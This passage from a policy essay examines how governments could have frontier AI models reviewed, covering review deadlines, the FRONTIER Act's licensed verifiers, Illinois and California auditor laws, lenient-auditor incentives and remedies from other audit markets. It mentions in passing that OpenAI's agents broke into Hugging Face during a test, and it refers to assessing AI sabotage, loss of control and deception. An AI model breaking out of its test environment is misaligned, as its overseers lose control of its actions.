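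Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. American merger law works somewhat like the second option. Companies can generally complete a large merger if the government has not acted within 30 days. But the government can demand more documents, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. It can also sue after the wait ends. So the companies know the wait will end, and they can't shorten it by holding back information.

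An AI law could borrow most of this. The review period should start only when the reviewers have a working copy of the model and the documents they need. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by providing access slowly. The reviewing body should have to give a written reason for any extension, and a judge should have to approve a second one. During the review, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

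An extension can deal with a busy month but not a permanent shortage of reviewers. In the starting case, a two-week extension would absorb the first year's backlog but not the second year's. The law could therefore require the reviewing body to publish how many reviews it finished on time, so that Congress would learn about a growing queue before models were released without review.

Khan also doubts that reviewing frontier models is too big a job for the government. Programmes that certify private assessors usually exist because there are too many products for officials to review, and she counts only about five frontier developers. She thinks government staff would be easier to keep independent than assessors paid by developers. She accepts that the work could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, and that a mix of public and private reviewers might then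 make sense. The calculation supports this caveat, because five developers are enough to overload 25 reviewers.

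## Independent reviewers paid by developers

Frontier developers can afford the reviewers that governments struggle to hire. Several laws and bills would therefore have developers pay private organisations to do much of the reviewing, just as listed companies already pay for their own financial audits.

The most complete plan is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring in the House of Representatives. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would give outsiders two separate jobs (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). An auditor would check every year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. A licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and mitigation were good enough.

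The audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a verifier.

The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an odd question for a technical firm. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but it takes a political judgement to decide whether faster drug discovery is worth a given chance of mass deaths. The Commerce Department could narrow the question when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

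### From licence to revocation

Both chambers of the Illinois legislature passed the state's audit requirement, by 52–5 and 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California's governor signed two laws on AI reviewers in September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for AI verifiers and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, but neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

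| Question | FRONTIER Act verifier | Illinois auditor | California reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | Commerce Department, by licence | Nobody | State designation is optional; registration is compulsory for some audits from 2029 |
| Who hires it? | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it wants one |
| What can it see? | Unredacted documents, staff and systems | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | Whatever the developer agrees to |
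| Who gets its report? | Commerce and the developer at the same time; public gets a redacted copy | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Developer |
| How does it lose its status? | Commerce revokes the licence | It has no licence to lose | State ends the designation or removes it from the register |

Anthropic's draft bill falls between the FRONTIER Act and Illinois's law. It would let developers pay registered evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA.

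To be licensed as a reviewer under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. A Commerce official would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The government would therefore still need people who can judge test methods, though far fewer than if it reviewed every model itself. The government could also consult expert panels.

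The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after Commerce first licensed one that could take on a client. If nobody qualified for a license, they would have no verification duty.

California's register has much weaker entry requirements. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must list their certifications, name the standards they use and describe themselves in at most 500 words. They must also assign competent people to each audit, but the state doesn't check this before registering them. SB 813 will probably be more selective, because the state must write criteria for expertise and independence by January 2028.

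California is regulating AI auditors before its frontier AI law requires any audits. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws prepare for later audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Illinois bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's findings, and bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for auditors but not for verifiers, for whom it relies on conflict-of-interest regulations that the Commerce Department would write. This is probably an oversight, and Congress should fix it, because verifiers have the more important job.

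Banning developers from tying a reviewer's pay to its findings doesn't stop them from hiring a different reviewer next time. SB 813, as printed by GovBuddy (2026), lets reviewers charge "reasonable market rates", so a lenient reviewer could earn as much as a strict one and keep its clients longer.

AB 1405 also bars people from auditing work for which they were materially responsible at the company in the previous 12 months, and from looking for a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law dropped that ban, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

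The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier see how the developer uses models internally, including before release. The verifier would have to disclose any material limit on what it saw. But the bill doesn't specifically mention giving the verifier computing power for tests or a version of the model without safeguards. The verifier would have to argue that these were "reasonably necessary", and a developer could dispute that for weeks.

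Illinois auditors are in a weaker position. The developer can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. These restrictions are reasonable for model weights or instructions for a dangerous experiment, but they would make it difficult to review a long safety record carefully.

A verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier conclusion. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on the reply. The section sets no fine for rejecting the advice, although Commerce's regulations could require a correction in some circumstances.

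Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be an improvement, because a correct objection may achieve little when the other side can ignore it, as EPA found with the Army Corps.

Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier had misled the department, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or approved models whose safeguards proved inadequate. A verifier could keep its licence after such a failure if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find.

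### What outside reviewers have done so far

Outside reviewers already contribute to model reports, but developers decide how much time reviewers get and what they see. For the September system cards, METR had ten business days and Apollo Research had three days.

METR has also reviewed developers' written arguments. In 2025 it examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. That year OpenAI consulted METR and other outside experts on its method for testing how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them to do harm. In the model card, OpenAI listed which recommendations it had adopted and which it had rejected. The list resembles the replies to comments in a final impact statement.

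These reviews are encouraging evidence of what a skilled outsider can find in a short time. They are weaker evidence that a market of paid verifiers would work, because METR has not charged developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. A reviewer that doesn't depend on fees is freer to criticize a developer, but it can still lose access to the developer's models, which may be as damaging to METR as losing a fee would be to a paid reviewer.

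In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic made its pledge as part of Amodei's call for slower development, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could watch dangerous tests as they run, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can end an arrangement it dislikes. An evaluator who works alongside the staff for months may also come to share their assumptions. The FRONTIER Act would make the arrangement more secure by giving verifiers a legal right of access for "ongoing assessment". An embedded evaluator's contract should at least let them publish a short statement if the company removes them or denies them something they asked to see.

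### The case for a verifier market

Advocates think private verifiers can keep up with AI better than a government agency or a fixed set of rules. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. The FRONTIER Act would therefore set a general standard and let verifiers compete to find better ways to test whether developers meet it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government.

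The argument about pay is strong, because developers could pay reviewers far more than government staff and still spend only a tiny share of their AI budgets on reviews. In the earlier example, five developers' 30 releases needed 1,200 staff-weeks of review, a year's work for about 26 full-time reviewers. If each reviewer cost $600,000 a year, twice the figure used for government staff, the total would be under $16 million, or roughly $3 million per developer. A company that only just met the bill's $10 billion spending threshold would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the reviews would cost it about 0.1% of that.

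Higher pay can attract specialists from developers, universities and security firms, but it can't quickly increase the total number of specialists. The FRONTIER Act eases the shortage slightly by letting verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. Five biosecurity specialists, for example, could then work for several verifiers instead of just one verifier.

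Competing methods would also be useful because nobody yet knows the best way to assess loss of control or deception. If three verifiers tested the same model differently and one found a serious problem, the others could learn from it, but only if it shared enough about its method. SB 813 requires designated verifiers to give the state an annual summary of their methods but lets them redact trade secrets, and a firm with a better test would want to keep it from competitors.

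Under the bill, the verifier would assess the developer's framework and practices, and how much the verifier tested each model would depend on the plan that Commerce had approved. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* therefore overstates the bill when it calls mandatory verification an "independent crash test of the products themselves".

### The danger of lenient verifiers

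A developer that wants to release a model soon has a reason to prefer a verifier who finds few problems. Competition among verifiers can increase the pressure to be lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

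Some developers will want a tougher reviewer, because a respected verifier's approval could reassure customers or insurers. Under SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by AI can consider an audit but can't treat it as conclusive, so a company has some reason to get a credible one. I doubt these incentives would outweigh the value of releasing a flagship model a month earlier.

The AI market would also have very few clients. If three verifiers shared five developers, a verifier with two clients could lose about half its income by upsetting one of them. Financial auditors have thousands of clients, yet they have given in to important ones. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved misleading accounts. The fee mattered much more to the partners and the office that handled Enron.

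Private verifiers would also struggle, as CAISI does, to find qualified people who are independent of the developers. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report their funding and check their own staff for conflicts, and GAO to report to Congress every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. GAO could warn Congress if the market was failing, but its reports wouldn't increase the supply of experts.

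There is no agreed way to recognise a good AI auditor. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that may not want to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable, because a registration number can make a weak auditor look officially approved despite the disclaimer the law requires.

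Advocates reply that Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. But catastrophes are too rare to be a good test of verifiers, as they are for developers' forecasts. If a lenient verifier's clients together had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be an 86% chance of no catastrophe in five years. Commerce would have to find bad work by examining the assessments themselves.

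### Remedies tried in other audit markets

The best evidence on fixing this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with several hundred plants. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

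The researchers changed several things at once for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

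This evidence is much stronger than most of the research on impact statements because the researchers had a proper comparison group, but it can't show how much each change contributed. A pollution reading is easier to check than an opinion about whether a safety framework is adequate. Even when a second team can repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, honest experts may disagree about what the result means.

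**Random assignment** would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. Congress reduced the plan to a study, and regulators never introduced the system. For AI, Commerce could choose at random from the verifiers qualified to review a particular model, excluding any with a conflict of interest. With three firms, the choice wouldn't be very random, but the developer would no longer control the next contract. Verifiers would compete less for customers, and that kind of competition caused the harm in New York. They could still compete on accuracy if Commerce gave more work to those whose findings held up.

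**Pooled fees** would work well with random assignment. Developers would pay a levy to the government, which would pay the verifiers. The Dutch Commission already charges a fee for each review and chooses the experts itself. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend those fees to pay for verification.

**Liability** is harder to get right. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that knowingly approved a dangerous model could not be sued if a resulting cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property but hurt nobody.

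Some protection from liability is sensible, because no small firm could pay for a catastrophe or easily insure against one. More liability doesn't necessarily produce better reviews. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after Congress made it easier to sue credit-rating agencies in 2010, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An AI verifier afraid of being sued might likewise raise too many objections. A fine of several times the verifier's fee for knowingly hiding a problem would be easier to insure against than an unlimited lawsuit.

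**Government spot checks** look the most practical, and some evidence from financial auditing supports them. A US regulator, the PCAOB, has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the early 2000s, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States and found that auditors the regulator could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive.

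The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and the text doesn't limit that work to the verifier the developer hired. CAISI could repeat some of the tests itself. Repeating one in five of the 30 reviews in the earlier example would take 240 staff-weeks, about 21% of what 25 government reviewers can do in a year. Verifiers shouldn't know in advance which reviews CAISI will repeat.

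Spot checks have little effect if the government is afraid to act on them. Revoking one of only three licences could leave a developer without a verifier, so Commerce might tolerate poor work to keep the system running. It would also need milder penalties, such as publishing the failed check or barring the verifier from new clients for a year.
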